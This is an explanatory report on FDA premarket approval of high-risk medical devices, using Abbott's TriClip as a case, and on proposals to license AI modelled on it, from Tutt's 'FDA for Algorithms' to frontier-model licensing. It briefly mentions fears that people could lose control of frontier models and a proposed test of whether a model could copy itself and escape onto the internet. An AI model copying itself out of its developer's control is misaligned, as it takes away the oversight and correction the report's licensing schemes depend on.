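# FDA Premarket Approval for High-Risk Medical Devices as a Model for Licensing AI

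## How the FDA approves high-risk medical devices

In the United States, a company that makes a pacemaker, an artificial heart valve or another high-risk medical device may not sell it until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. Since the lawyer Andrew Tutt called for "An FDA for Algorithms" in 2017, researchers, officials and heads of AI companies have proposed a similar approval requirement for dangerous algorithms and, more recently, for the most capable AI models. Most new medical devices never go through premarket approval, and what the AI proposals could borrow from the process depends on details like this.

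The system dates from the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, although new drugs had needed the FDA's permission since 1938. Congress passed the Amendments after reports that an intrauterine contraceptive device had harmed thousands of women, according to Medical Design Briefs' *FDA Notes 40th Anniversary of Medical Device Amendments*. According to the FDA's *Overview of Medical Device Classification and Reclassification*, the agency places each type of device in one of three classes based on its risk and the controls it needs. Class I covers the simplest products, such as elastic bandages. Their makers must meet general controls, which require them to register with the FDA, follow manufacturing rules and report injuries. Class II adds special controls for the type of device, such as a performance standard or a required test.

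A device belongs in Class III when these controls cannot give enough assurance and the device supports or sustains life, is of substantial importance in preventing impairment of health, or presents, in the words of the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)*, "a potential, unreasonable risk of illness or injury". Its maker then needs premarket approval (PMA) to sell it, which the FDA grants only on valid scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective for its intended use. A new type of device with nothing comparable on the market also goes into Class III by default, whatever its risk, until the FDA agrees to move it to a lower class.

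### The standard of proof

Section 860.7 of title 21 of the federal regulations, which the FDA issued in 1978 and still applies, sets out the legal tests for safety and effectiveness. The manufacturer must show that its device meets them. It may submit any evidence it likes, but under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) the agency relies only on "valid scientific evidence". Besides controlled trials, this includes partially controlled studies, objective trials without matched controls, well-documented case histories by qualified experts, and reports of significant human experience with a marketed device. In each case, qualified experts must be able to conclude "fairly and responsibly" from the evidence that there is reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. Isolated case reports, random experience and unsubstantiated opinion do not qualify, although the FDA may still use them to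 identify a device as questionable.

There is reasonable assurance that a device is safe when valid evidence shows that "the probable benefits to health" from its intended uses and conditions of use, with adequate directions and warnings, "outweigh any probable risks". The evidence must also show that this use poses no unreasonable risk of illness or injury. A device is effective when, "in a significant portion of the target population", its intended use "will provide clinically significant results". Proof of effectiveness must come mainly from well-controlled investigations, unless the FDA finds that this requirement is not reasonably applicable to the device and accepts other valid evidence as sufficient.

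According to the FDA's *PMA Clinical Studies*, a well-controlled investigation has stated objectives, a way of choosing subjects that limits bias, and a comparison group. The comparison may be with no treatment, a placebo, an established treatment or historical records of similar patients. The tested device must also have a standardised design and performance, so that the results apply to the device the company will sell.

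Judging safety under this definition means weighing a device's benefits against its risks, which depends on who will use the device and for what. The FDA could accept a risk in an implant for people with failing hearts but reject an application to use the same implant in people with mild symptoms.

### One device from trial to approval

The TriClip G4 is a clip that a cardiologist guides through a vein into the heart, where its arms grip the flaps of a leaking tricuspid valve. Abbott, its maker, had to test it on people before applying to sell it. For such a trial, a company needs an investigational device exemption, which allows it to use an unapproved device. Under the eCFR's *§ 812.2 Applicability*, a company running a lower-risk study can usually treat its exemption as granted if it labels the device properly and gets approval from an ethics board. A trial of a heart implant needs approval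 from both an ethics board and the FDA.

The FDA gave the TriClip breakthrough status in November 2020, according to the agency's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2024). Breakthrough status brings extra meetings with reviewers and priority in the review queue. In slides for the device's advisory panel, the FDA stressed that the status does not change the legal standard. It also stressed that the agency may accept more uncertainty before approval, balancing the data it wants beforehand against data it can collect afterwards.

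Abbott's main trial, TRILUMINATE, randomly assigned patients one to one to the clip or to medical therapy alone. Its measure of success was a win ratio. Statisticians compare each clip patient with each control patient on the most serious outcome first, move to a less serious one only if the pair ties, and then divide the clip's wins by its losses. HCPLive (2024) reported a ratio of 1.48, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.06 to 2.13, which means clip patients did better in about three comparisons for every two in which they did worse. However, the one-year results that Sorajja and colleagues published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2023 showed no apparent difference between the groups in deaths or hospital stays for heart failure, and the benefit was in how patients felt.

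The FDA received the application on 2 March 2023, according to a third-party copy of its record, *Tricuspid Valve Repair Device, Percutaneously Delivered*. The FDA's *PMA Application Contents* lists what an application must include, starting with laboratory and animal studies of properties such as wear, shelf life and compatibility with living tissue. The application must also include the full clinical data, with an individual report on every subject who died or dropped out, the proposed labelling, and enough manufacturing detail for an informed reader to judge the manufacturer's quality control. The applicant must list every published report it knows of on the device's safety or effectiveness, including adverse ones, and keep the application up to date during the review.

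FDA staff first check that the application is complete, and the agency refuses to file one that lacks required elements. Then the scientific review begins, and reviewers are supposed to tell the company about any serious deficiencies within 90 days. Inspectors visit factories to check manufacturing, and others audit trial sites and compare the sites' records with the submitted data.

For some devices, the FDA also convenes a panel of outside experts. The panel for Abbott's TriClip met on 13 February 2024 to consider whether the device led to "improvement of health status" in patients whose tricuspid valve leaked severely and caused symptoms despite treatment, according to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Circulatory System Devices Panel Meeting* (2024). The panel voted 14 to 0 that the device was safe, 12 to 2 that it was effective, and 13 to 1 that its benefits outweighed its risks, CRTonline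 reported. HCPLive's *FDA Panel Votes in Favor of Abbott TriClip for Tricuspid Regurgitation* (2024) quotes the cardiologist Paul Hauptman, who cast the one dissenting vote on benefits and risks. He was troubled that patients' use of diuretics had not changed and that the biomarkers showed no consistent pattern.

The FDA approved the clip on 1 April 2024, thirteen months after receiving the application, for improving quality of life and functional status. As conditions of approval, Abbott had to run a post-approval study, whose protocol the agency accepted that May (*P230007 S003*), and continue following the patients from the original trial (*P230007 S004*). PMA holders also file periodic reports and need permission for changes that affect safety or effectiveness. Abbott applied in February 2025 to make minor alterations to one shaft in the clip's delivery system and received a decision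 in May (*P230007 S010*).

The FDA doesn't have to follow a panel's advice. In August 2023 another panel considered Medtronic's Symplicity Spyral, a catheter that treats high blood pressure by destroying nerves around the kidneys. The panel voted 13 to 0 that the device was safe and 7 to 6 that it was effective, but split evenly on whether its benefits outweighed its risks, and the chairman broke the tie against the device, according to Cardiac Interventions Today's *FDA Advisory Panel Split on Medtronic Symplicity Spyral Renal Denervation* (2023). The FDA still approved the device that November and required a post-approval study. Panels have also become rare. The FDA's *Agenda for Quarterly Meeting on MDUFA V (FY 2023-2027) Performance* (2026) lists four applications slated for panel review in fiscal 2023, three in 2024, none in 2025 and one in the first nine months of fiscal 2026.

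### Clearance, De Novo and supplements

Most devices that need the FDA's permission get it through 510(k) clearance rather than premarket approval (PMA). The maker picks a device already legally on the market, called the predicate, and shows that its own is substantially equivalent in intended use and technology. It does not have to prove safety and effectiveness from scratch. Because a cleared device can serve as the predicate for the next one, a chain of clearances may go back to a product that was on sale before 28 May 1976 and that nobody ever tested to the PMA standard.

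De Novo classification is for new devices that have no predicate but pose only low or moderate risk. The maker asks the FDA to put the device in Class I or II instead of Class III. If the FDA agrees, the maker may sell the device. According to FDA slides on the process, the device can then serve as a predicate, which lets makers of later devices use the 510(k) route.

A fourth kind of filing, the PMA supplement, covers changes to an approved device. The FDA's *Financial Report to Congress* distinguishes panel-track supplements from 180-day supplements. A panel-track supplement is for a new use or a significant change that calls for substantial clinical data. A 180-day supplement is for a significant change in design, materials, software or labelling that needs little or no new clinical data. Real-time supplements cover minor changes.

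The fees in the table come from the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)*, and the counts and times come from its *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025. The review goals count only days when the FDA has the file. The average times also include days when the company is preparing answers, and are for the latest year with complete figures.

| Route | Standard fee, fiscal 2027 | Submissions, fiscal 2025 | FDA's review goal | Average total time |
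|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original PMA | $636,732 | 90, with panel-track supplements | 180 days; 320 with a panel | 302 days (fiscal 2023) |
| Panel-track supplement | $509,386 | counted above | as for a PMA | counted above |
| 180-day supplement | $95,510 | 215 | 180 days | not reported |
| Real-time supplement | $44,571 | 276 | 90 days | not reported |
| De Novo request | $191,020 | 69 | 150 days | not reported |
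| 510(k) | $28,653 | 4,151 | 90 days | 139 days (fiscal 2024) |

Small businesses pay a quarter of these fees. The fee is a small part of what a PMA costs, since the company also pays for the trials. According to the FDA, device review cost $683 million in fiscal 2025 and took the equivalent of 2,048 full-time staff. Industry fees covered 60 per cent of that cost.

The FDA later reported that it took an average of 171 days to decide fiscal 2024 applications that did not go to a panel, and that companies took another 149 days to answer its questions. It judged 20 per cent of the fiscal 2023 applications in this group "not approvable", and 13 per cent of those from fiscal 2024. A "not approvable" letter explains what is wrong with the application, and the company can try again. Companies sent the FDA 4,502 requests for early advice in fiscal 2025, and weak projects presumably drop out before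 anyone applies, so the low refusal rate alone does not show that the review is lenient.

Emergo by UL's *US FDA issues 2025 annual report medical device regulatory activities* counts decisions instead of submissions. It reports 3,238 clearances, 27 De Novo grants, 41 original PMAs and 2,210 PMA supplements in 2025. For each original PMA, which requires the full review, the FDA approved about 54 changes to devices that already had premarket approval.

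### How drug approval differs

The FDA regulates drugs and medical devices differently in ways that matter to anyone copying either system, most plainly in which products need approval. Every new drug needs approval before sale, however mild, while device law requires approval for only one class of devices and sets lighter requirements for the rest.

The drug statute is also stricter about evidence, requiring "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from adequate and well-controlled investigations. The FDA long read this as at least two trials, but since 1997 it has had express authority to accept one with confirmatory evidence. The device rule allows the wider range of evidence described above, and device makers commonly rely on a single pivotal trial. One reason is that a surgeon cannot easily give a placebo implant, and results depend partly on the skill of whoever puts the device in. Devices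 also change more than drugs. A drug's active molecule stays the same for as long as the company sells it, while engineers keep revising a pacemaker, which is why device makers file so many supplements.

### What approval does to lawsuits

Approval gives a device maker some protection from state law as well as access to the market. The 1976 Amendments bar states from imposing device requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones, and the Supreme Court has had to decide whether an injured patient's lawsuit counts as such a requirement.

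In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that federal law largely did not block state-law claims over a device cleared through the 510(k) process. The case concerned Lora Lohr's pacemaker, which had failed. The Court reasoned that the FDA had only found the pacemaker equivalent to an older one and had required no particular design, so there was little for state law to contradict. It noted that the agency spent about 20 hours on an average 510(k) review and 1,200 on a premarket approval (PMA) review.

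*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) reached the opposite result. A balloon catheter with premarket approval had burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery during surgery. The justices held, eight to one, that approval imposes federal requirements specific to the device, because the maker may not depart from the approved design without permission. A jury that found the design defective would be adding its own requirement.

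Patients can still bring a "parallel claim", which alleges that the company broke a federal requirement and that state law forbids the same thing. *Buckman* (2001) barred suits that accuse a maker of defrauding the FDA. Tschider (2021), in *Medical Device Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that injuries from extensively reviewed devices are "nearly non-recoverable except in very limited circumstances". The drug statute has no such preemption clause for prescription medicines, and in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the Supreme Court let a patient sue over the warnings on an approved drug.

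The bargain is defensible if the FDA's review is thorough enough to replace a jury's, so the quality of the evidence behind approvals matters.

### How strong the evidence has been

Dhruva, Bero and Redberg reviewed the evidence for 78 high-risk, life-sustaining cardiovascular devices in *Strength of Study Evidence Examined by the FDA in Premarket Approval of Cardiovascular Devices* (*JAMA*, 2009), using the FDA's public summaries. The agency approved the devices from 2000 to 2007 through premarket approval, its strictest route, on the basis of 123 studies. Only 27 per cent of the studies were randomised and 14 per cent blinded. The applications for 65 per cent of the devices relied on a single study. Eighty-eight per cent of the primary endpoints were surrogates, which are measurements, such as the width of an artery, that stand in for outcomes a patient would notice.

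Supplements raise a separate problem because they can make a device very different from the version tested in patients. Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim (*JAMA*, 2014) traced pacemakers, defibrillators and related implants from 1979 to 2012 and found 77 original approvals followed by 5,829 supplements, a median of 50 per original. More than a third of the supplements changed the design. Significant changes go through 180-day supplements, and 23 per cent of those approved from 2010 to 2012 contained new clinical data.

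Most such changes are probably harmless, and bench tests are enough to evaluate many of them, but some changes are harmful. Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis, a thin wire connecting a defibrillator to the heart, reached the market in 2004 through a supplement without a trial in patients. Medtronic withdrew it in 2007 because the wires were prone to fracture, after surgeons had implanted about 268,000 of them. A federal appeals court later upheld the dismissal of patients' suits, relying on *Riegel*.

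Later figures are somewhat better. Zheng, Dhruva and Redberg (*JAMA*, 2017) looked at 78 panel-track supplements approved between 2006 and 2015, which require substantial clinical data. Of the 83 studies supporting them, 45 per cent were randomised and 30 per cent were blinded, with a median of 185 patients and six months of follow-up. The two samples cover different kinds of approval, so comparing them cannot prove a trend. The TriClip's trial would rank well in either sample because it was randomised, but its patients knew whether they had received a clip, and that knowledge can easily affect an outcome like quality of life.

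## Tutt's 2017 proposal for an algorithm agency

In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), Andrew Tutt proposed a federal agency whose approval developers would need before selling or distributing certain complex and dangerous algorithms. Tutt was then a Justice Department lawyer, writing in a personal capacity. Developers would have to show that their algorithm was safe and effective for its intended use, as the FDA requires for new drugs and Class III devices, and that they had taken satisfactory steps against harmful misuse. Tutt compared algorithms to drugs, but his plan to review only the riskiest algorithms is closer to how the FDA treats devices.

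### Why courts and markets might be too slow

Tutt is concerned with machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Such programs can fail in ways that their makers cannot explain. In 2011 IBM's Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but also answered "Toronto" to a clue about US cities. Its engineers had several theories about why, but had no easy way to teach it not to repeat the mistake.

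When a program like this hurts someone, Tutt argues, a court may struggle to decide whether the program did anything wrong. Judges know what a negligent driver is, but a self-driving car might deliberately cause one collision to prevent a worse one. The cause can also be hard to trace. If a hiring program rejects too many women, the reason could be a programming mistake, poor training data, wider discrimination that the data reflect, or chance. Even when the cause is clear, it may be unclear who should pay, because one company may write the code, another may sell the training data, and a third may adapt the program for a purpose the first did not foresee.

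Tutt gives three reasons why lawsuits and reputation will not correct the harms algorithms cause quickly enough, drawing on Eric Posner and Glen Weyl's earlier argument for an "FDA" for financial products. Buyers cannot easily judge the benefits and risks of a complex algorithm. An opaque algorithm may cause damage that builds up slowly or happens very rarely, and people may not trace it to the algorithm. Some algorithms are unusually dangerous, such as those that run a power grid or assist in surgery.

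Not all of these problems support approval before sale. Congress could address the difficulty of proving fault by making sellers pay for the harm they cause whether or not anyone was careless, and it could make causes easier to trace by requiring developers to keep better records. The danger of sudden, grave harm is the best reason for a check before sale, because a court can only award money afterwards and the company may not have enough to pay.

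Tutt also argued that the job should go to one new federal agency. If the states did it, developers would face up to fifty different standards. If existing agencies did it, the same algorithm might have to meet one set of rules in a car and another in a drone, and each agency would have to build its own expertise. He expected developers to welcome a federal agency because it could shield them from state law. As *Riegel* showed for devices, such protection leaves injured people worse off if reviewers miss something.

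### What the agency would do

In its mildest role, the agency would set standards. It would sort algorithms into classes, say how well they should perform and how explainable they should be, and develop rules for dividing liability among coders, distributors and users.

The agency could also require disclosure. A light rule would have outside organisations certify a company's code or training data without revealing trade secrets. A stronger rule would require companies to describe in general terms how an algorithm works and which errors it is most likely to make, much as listed companies describe their business to investors. For some algorithms, the agency could order the release of technical details, overriding state protection for trade secrets.

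Tutt would reserve the third and most forceful role, approval before sale, for sufficiently complex algorithms in critical uses. The agency would work with the applicant to design studies that could prove the algorithm met a performance standard. It could then limit the approval to stated uses. For example, it might approve a driving algorithm only for cruise control on highways, and anyone who used it elsewhere could face legal penalties for "off-label" use.

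The FDA can punish a manufacturer for promoting an unapproved use of a drug or device, but a doctor may generally prescribe an approved drug or use an approved device for another purpose. Tutt's proposal would also prohibit users from putting an algorithm to unapproved uses, and that would be hard to enforce for software that people can copy and modify.

### The scale from Type 0 to Type 4

To show how the agency might decide which algorithms need scrutiny, Tutt sketched a scale of complexity.

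| Type | Tutt's nickname | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White Box | Follows a fixed set of instructions |
| 1 | Grey Box | Is not fully determined in advance, but people can easily predict and explain it |
| 2 | Black Box | Is difficult or impossible to predict or explain |
| 3 | Sentient | Can pass a Turing test, which Tutt equates with human intelligence or better |
| 4 | Singularity | Can repeatedly improve itself |

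The FDA classifies devices by the risk they pose in use. Tutt's scale leaves out potential for harm, so it gives quite different results. Software that runs a pacemaker on fixed rules would be Type 0, although a pacemaker is a high-risk device. A film recommendation system could be Type 2, although Tutt says such systems are not necessarily dangerous if they fail. Elsewhere in the article, he says the agency should also consider an algorithm's potential for harm.

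Of Tutt's categories, Type 3 has held up worst. In a Turing test, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to pick out the person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, analysed 1,023 games with a five-minute limit. Judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time when it was told to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture, but 36 per cent of the time when it had minimal instructions. The same model would therefore be Type 3 or Type 2 depending on its prompt.

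A later study, Segersven and Henttonen's *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), had similar results. They ran the test in Finnish with no time limit and had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own role instructions. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. With so few games, the study could have missed a modest ability to spot the machine. The judges often took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, which misled them more often than it helped. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the test measures whether a system can pass as a member of a particular social world, and they reject it as a test of intelligence.

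There is also no agreed pass mark. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the 70 per cent figure often linked to the test comes from a separate prediction Turing made about machines around the year 2000. It also describes a larger experiment in which more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats, and those facing a bot identified it correctly 60 per cent of the time. A regulator would have to choose the judges, the time limit and the threshold, and would still learn little about whether the system was dangerous.

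### A standard for self-driving cars

Tutt's sample performance standards are more useful because they cover specific applications. A stock-trading algorithm would need a predictable level of volatility, which its operator would report to investors. A program that screens job applicants could not under-represent any protected group by more than 20 per cent. A self-driving car would have to stay below 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, with 95 per cent statistical confidence, and below 80 injuries over the same distance.

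Tutt based the car figures on the risk of death and injury on American roads in 2012. The risk of death is measured by the number of people killed, and some crashes kill more than one person, so human drivers had slightly fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. A car could therefore meet the standard while having slightly more fatal accidents than human drivers.

Suppose a developer tries to prove that its car meets the fatality standard by driving it. If fatal accidents occur independently at a constant average rate of *r* per mile (a Poisson process), the chance of driving *m* miles without one is e^(−*rm*). For a car exactly at Tutt's limit, this chance falls to 5 per cent when *rm* reaches about 3.0, the natural logarithm of 20. The developer must therefore drive about 265 million miles (3.0 ÷ 1.13 × 100 million) without a fatal accident. A hundred cars driving nonstop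 at 25 miles an hour cover 21.9 million miles a year, so they would need about 12 years.

A single fatal accident would raise the requirement to about 420 million miles. Even a car with half the permitted rate of fatal accidents has only about a 22 per cent chance of passing the shorter test, which requires driving 265 million miles without a fatal accident.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation had published a similar calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Using a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they arrived at 275 million miles, or 12.5 years of driving for a hundred cars. They also calculated that the cars would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles to estimate their death rate to within 20 per cent.

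Injuries are common enough to make a better test. If a car had 60 injuries per 100 million miles, roughly 55 million miles of driving would probably be enough to show that it was below Tutt's limit of 80. But developers revise driving software often, and after each significant change the agency would have to decide whether the earlier miles still counted.

The FDA does not demand this much certainty about rare harms from devices. By the same arithmetic, even if a device harms nobody in a study of 185 patients, the median in Zheng and colleagues' sample, the study can rule out only risks above about 1.6 per cent. An algorithm agency would probably have to accept similar uncertainty, relying on injuries, near misses and simulations before sale and counting deaths afterwards.

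### What the FDA's history proves

Tutt expected critics to say that it was too early to regulate algorithms, that algorithms needed little oversight, or that regulation does more harm than good. He answered mainly with the history of the FDA, whose critics had made similar objections for a century.

The Food and Drugs Act of 1906, passed after public anger over adulterated and mislabelled products, set rules for purity and labelling but still let companies sell new drugs without testing them. In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved sulfanilamide, a foul-tasting antibacterial drug, in diethylene glycol to make it more palatable to children. The company had not checked the mixture for toxicity, and diethylene glycol, which is used in antifreeze, is poisonous. The mixture killed more than 100 people, many of them children. Congress responded with the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which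 required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already used abroad, but had run no controlled trials. The FDA delayed approval for a year because the company's claims did not match the results of even cursory animal tests. During that year, evidence emerged that the drug caused birth defects. Thousands of children around the world were born with severe disabilities, but only a handful in the United States, where the company had already handed out tens of thousands of doses as an experiment. In 1962 Congress tightened the rules for trials and, as the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) recounts, made effectiveness part of the FDA's review.

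The thalidomide case is good evidence for review before sale, since the FDA could hold the drug back only because of the 1938 law. The history as a whole supports Tutt's claim that disasters lead Congress to regulate. But it cannot show that drug approval prevents more deaths than it causes, because deaths among people waiting for a drug rarely cause a scandal. It is also weak evidence of how well an agency could predict the failures of algorithms. A simple toxicity test would have exposed the danger of the 1937 medicine, whereas Tutt bases his case on learning algorithms being hard to predict.

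All these events concern drugs, but the 1976 law on devices also followed a scandal and fits the same pattern.

### Political independence after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Tutt wanted the agency to be insulated from politics and modeled it on the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which had a single director whom the president could not dismiss without cause. A federal appeals court had found this arrangement unconstitutional in 2016, and Tutt acknowledged that a commission might need to lead his agency instead. The Supreme Court struck down the CFPB director's protection in 2020 and a similar one at the Federal Housing Finance Agency in 2021, according to Ballotpedia.

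The Supreme Court undermined the commission model in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). It held, by six votes to three, that the president may remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, and it overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had allowed Congress to protect them from such removal. The commission makes binding rules, decides cases internally and sues companies in federal court. Tutt wanted his agency to have the same powers, so its leaders would almost certainly be removable too. On the same day, the Court upheld protection for governors of the Federal Reserve because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI agency would not have.

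Congress still has weaker ways to limit a president's influence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). It can require the Senate to confirm an agency's leaders, and it can prevent the agency from acting without a minimum number of commissioners or a supermajority. Voting rules like these could also slow the agency or stop it from acting.

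The decision does not prevent Congress from requiring approval before sale. The FDA approves both drugs and devices, even though it is part of an ordinary government department and its commissioner has no protection from removal. But the decision means that a president who disliked the rulings of Tutt's agency could replace the people making them.

The 2024 ruling in *Loper Bright* affects the broad mandate that Tutt wanted, because courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. The AI Now Institute therefore advises Congress to spell out any power it gives a new agency to interpret the law.

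### Cost, delay and capture

In the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (2023), Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson argue that no single kind of expertise could justify such an agency. Technical knowledge of AI may be worth pooling, but judging its use in policing or transport requires knowledge that other agencies already have. This is a serious problem for Tutt's plan, because an agency could know exactly how an algorithm worked and still be badly placed to judge whether its benefits in a hospital outweighed its risks.

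Thierer and Chilson also warn about delay. Developers update AI systems weekly or even daily, so an audit could be out of date before it was finished. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (2026), whose authors describe the 2023 article as their own, extends this argument with examples from drug approval. The FDA first approved the beta blocker propranolol in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and the essay cites estimates that delays to this and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. People blame officials when an approved drug does harm, but not for the "invisible graveyard" of patients who died waiting.

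The essay contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the lifespan of AI models, which "often come and go in just 10-15 months". But the drug figure runs from discovery to registration, so it includes laboratory work and trials as well as the FDA's review. The objection still holds, because a device's premarket approval takes 302 days on average, which would use up most of the commercial life of a model that lasted a year.

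The best-known cost figures for devices come from a 2010 survey of more than 200 companies by Josh Makower, a device entrepreneur and investor, and two colleagues. On average, the companies put the cost of taking a device from concept to premarket approval at about $94 million, including $75 million for stages linked to the FDA. For a product with 510(k) clearance, the total was about $31 million. The companies estimated their own costs, and trade associations for device makers and venture capital investors supported the survey. The FDA-linked spending also includes trials that a careful company might have run anyway. The figures are therefore a poor measure of how much regulation adds to costs, but they show why a small company might struggle to get through a full review.

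Thierer and Chilson expect large companies, which can pay for lawyers and withstand long delays, to help write rules that raise their rivals' costs. Tutt conceded that a powerful central agency might come to serve the industry it regulates, but thought dividing the work among agencies was more likely to lead to incoherence and inaction.

The AI Now Institute, which is far more sympathetic to regulation, shares the worry about capture. It points out that the FDA negotiates its fees with industry every five years and reports back on how it has used the money. Scott Gottlieb joined Pfizer's board within four months of announcing his resignation as FDA commissioner. An AI regulator would probably also need to rent computing power for its tests from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which sell AI products themselves.

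### The evidence that approval produces

According to the institute, the main benefit of approval is that it makes companies produce evidence that nobody would otherwise have. Its report draws on the law professor Amy Kapczynski, who argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until a regulator gave companies a reason to find out. AI companies likewise have little reason to investigate their own products. They can treat fines as a routine expense, but they have to take a request for evidence seriously if they can't sell a product until they supply it.

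The report also contrasts approval with red-teaming, in which testers try to make an AI system misbehave. Companies usually choose the methods and measures for these tests, and the testers look for weaknesses without assessing whether the product works. Under approval, a company would also have to provide evidence of the product's benefits, which a regulator needs to judge whether a risk is worth taking.

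This is a better argument for Tutt's proposal than the history of drug disasters, because it applies even if the agency rarely turns anyone down. But it does not support every part of his plan. The institute takes no position on whether to create a new agency, and many of the experts it consulted answered "No, at least not in that exact form". It thinks FDA-style review works best for particular applications, where a reviewer can say what the product is for. It is much less confident about general-purpose models, because nobody knows all their uses in advance.

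The report deals mainly with drugs, but the argument about evidence also holds for devices. Abbott ran a randomised trial of the TriClip because it needed the results to sell the device. But companies have little reason to do more than reviewers demand, as the scarcity of randomised trials in Dhruva and colleagues' sample suggests. If an algorithm agency accepted weak studies, companies would submit them, even if the agency had full power to block a sale.

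## Proposals to require approval of frontier AI models

Tutt wanted to require approval for particular algorithms in critical uses. Since 2023, most proposals have instead covered frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Supporters fear that such a model could help someone make a biological weapon or attack computer networks, or that people could lose control of it.

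Governments could require a licence for the developer, for a training run or for the release of a model. A developer's licence would let a company work on frontier models, much as a banking licence lets a company take deposits. A training licence would let it do the months of computing that produce one model, and a release licence would let it offer the finished model to others. A regulator could take away a developer's licence over poor security before the company had built anything dangerous, but the regulator would learn little from the licence about the company's next model. A release licence would rest on tests of the model itself, but it would come too late if thieves had already copied the model.

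Premarket approval of a device is a licence to release it. A company also needs the FDA's permission before it tries a heart implant on patients, and drug law has a similar rule. But nobody needs the FDA's permission to build a prototype and test it in a laboratory, so a licence for a training run has no close equivalent for devices or drugs.

Many plans called an "FDA for AI" do not involve approval. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed design for an AI regulator, defines approval regulation as a scheme in which a company cannot legally market a product, or sometimes even develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on experiments. An audit scheme has outsiders check the product or the company, but the company may be free to ignore them. A disclosure scheme only requires the company to report what it knows.

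### From a Senate hearing to a bill

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability, which could revoke the licence of a company that broke its safety standards. At the same hearing Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology, asked for an FDA-like review before large-scale release, which would weigh a model's risks against its benefits. Altman suggested testing whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet, but neither man explained how much evidence a developer would need. Altman also ran one of the few companies that could easily afford a licence, the kind of situation critics of Tutt's plan had in mind when they warned of regulatory capture.

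Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the Democrat and the Republican who led the subcommittee, published a framework for legislation that September. An independent body would license companies that maintained programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, governing data and reporting incidents, and could audit applicants. This resembles the FDA's inspection of a factory more than its approval of a product, because a company would need a testing programme but its models would not have to achieve any particular result. The senators also wanted people to be able to sue AI companies for harm, whereas premarket approval shields device makers from many such suits.

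In September 2025 they introduced another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Developers of the largest models would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them, or pay at least $1 million a day. The bill would require testing but not approval, because it sets no score that a model must reach. A company that cooperated could still deploy a model that had alarming results. The department would also have to propose a permanent system to Congress.

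### The case for controlling development

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues treat licensing as one of several ways to enforce safety standards. They would reserve it for the highest-risk AI, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and weaker measures look inadequate. They thought that licensing the models of 2023 might be excessive. The paper's 24 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and not all 24 endorsed every claim.

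To get and keep a licence to release a model, a developer would have to meet certain standards. The developer would assess whether the model had dangerous capabilities and whether people could control it, and would let outside experts examine it. The results would determine whether and how the developer could release the model, and the developer would repeat the assessment if important new information emerged.

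Anderljung and colleagues compare licensing a model's release to drug approval but doubt that it would be enough. Someone could steal a model before its release. Staff and paid testers use models before the public does, and a company might never release a model but use it to create intellectual property to sell. The paper therefore considers a further licence for development, which could require good security, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run. It cites as precedents the special certificates that experimental aircraft need and the American rules for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens.

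For these reasons, a regulator may need to act before a model is released, but not all of them justify requiring permission for each training run. Security against theft depends mostly on the developer's buildings, staff and computer systems, so a regulator could make it a condition of the developer's licence. The best reason to license individual runs is that a model might become dangerous during training, before anyone has decided whether to use it.

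### *Safe before sale*

The proposal closest to FDA practice is the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop. They interviewed 20 experts and compared the FDA's oversight of Class III medical software with the oversight of foundation models, which are general-purpose models that other companies can build on. They concluded that these models are at least as complex as Class III devices, more novel, and potentially as dangerous.

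The proposed approval process would start before training. A developer would tell the regulator about any large training run it planned, much as device makers consult the FDA early, and would document its data. A register of advanced chips, modelled on the FDA's unique identifiers for devices, would help the regulator find unreported training runs.

The developer and the regulator would then agree on what the tests should measure, just as a device company and the FDA agree on a trial's endpoints. Independent auditors would test the model. The developer would also try to make its own model misbehave and would have to report the results. If nobody yet knew what to measure, the developer could first release the model to a small group, such as vetted researchers. Stein and Dunlop liken this limited release to a clinical trial.

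Before general release, the developer would have to submit all this evidence and prove that the model was safe. The regulator would decide, and could consult independent experts and members of the public in uncertain cases. Using an approved model in a critical setting would require a second approval. An energy regulator, for example, would decide whether the model could help run a power system, but could rely on the first approval for much of the evidence. The FDA has a similar rule for off-the-shelf software in high-risk medical settings.

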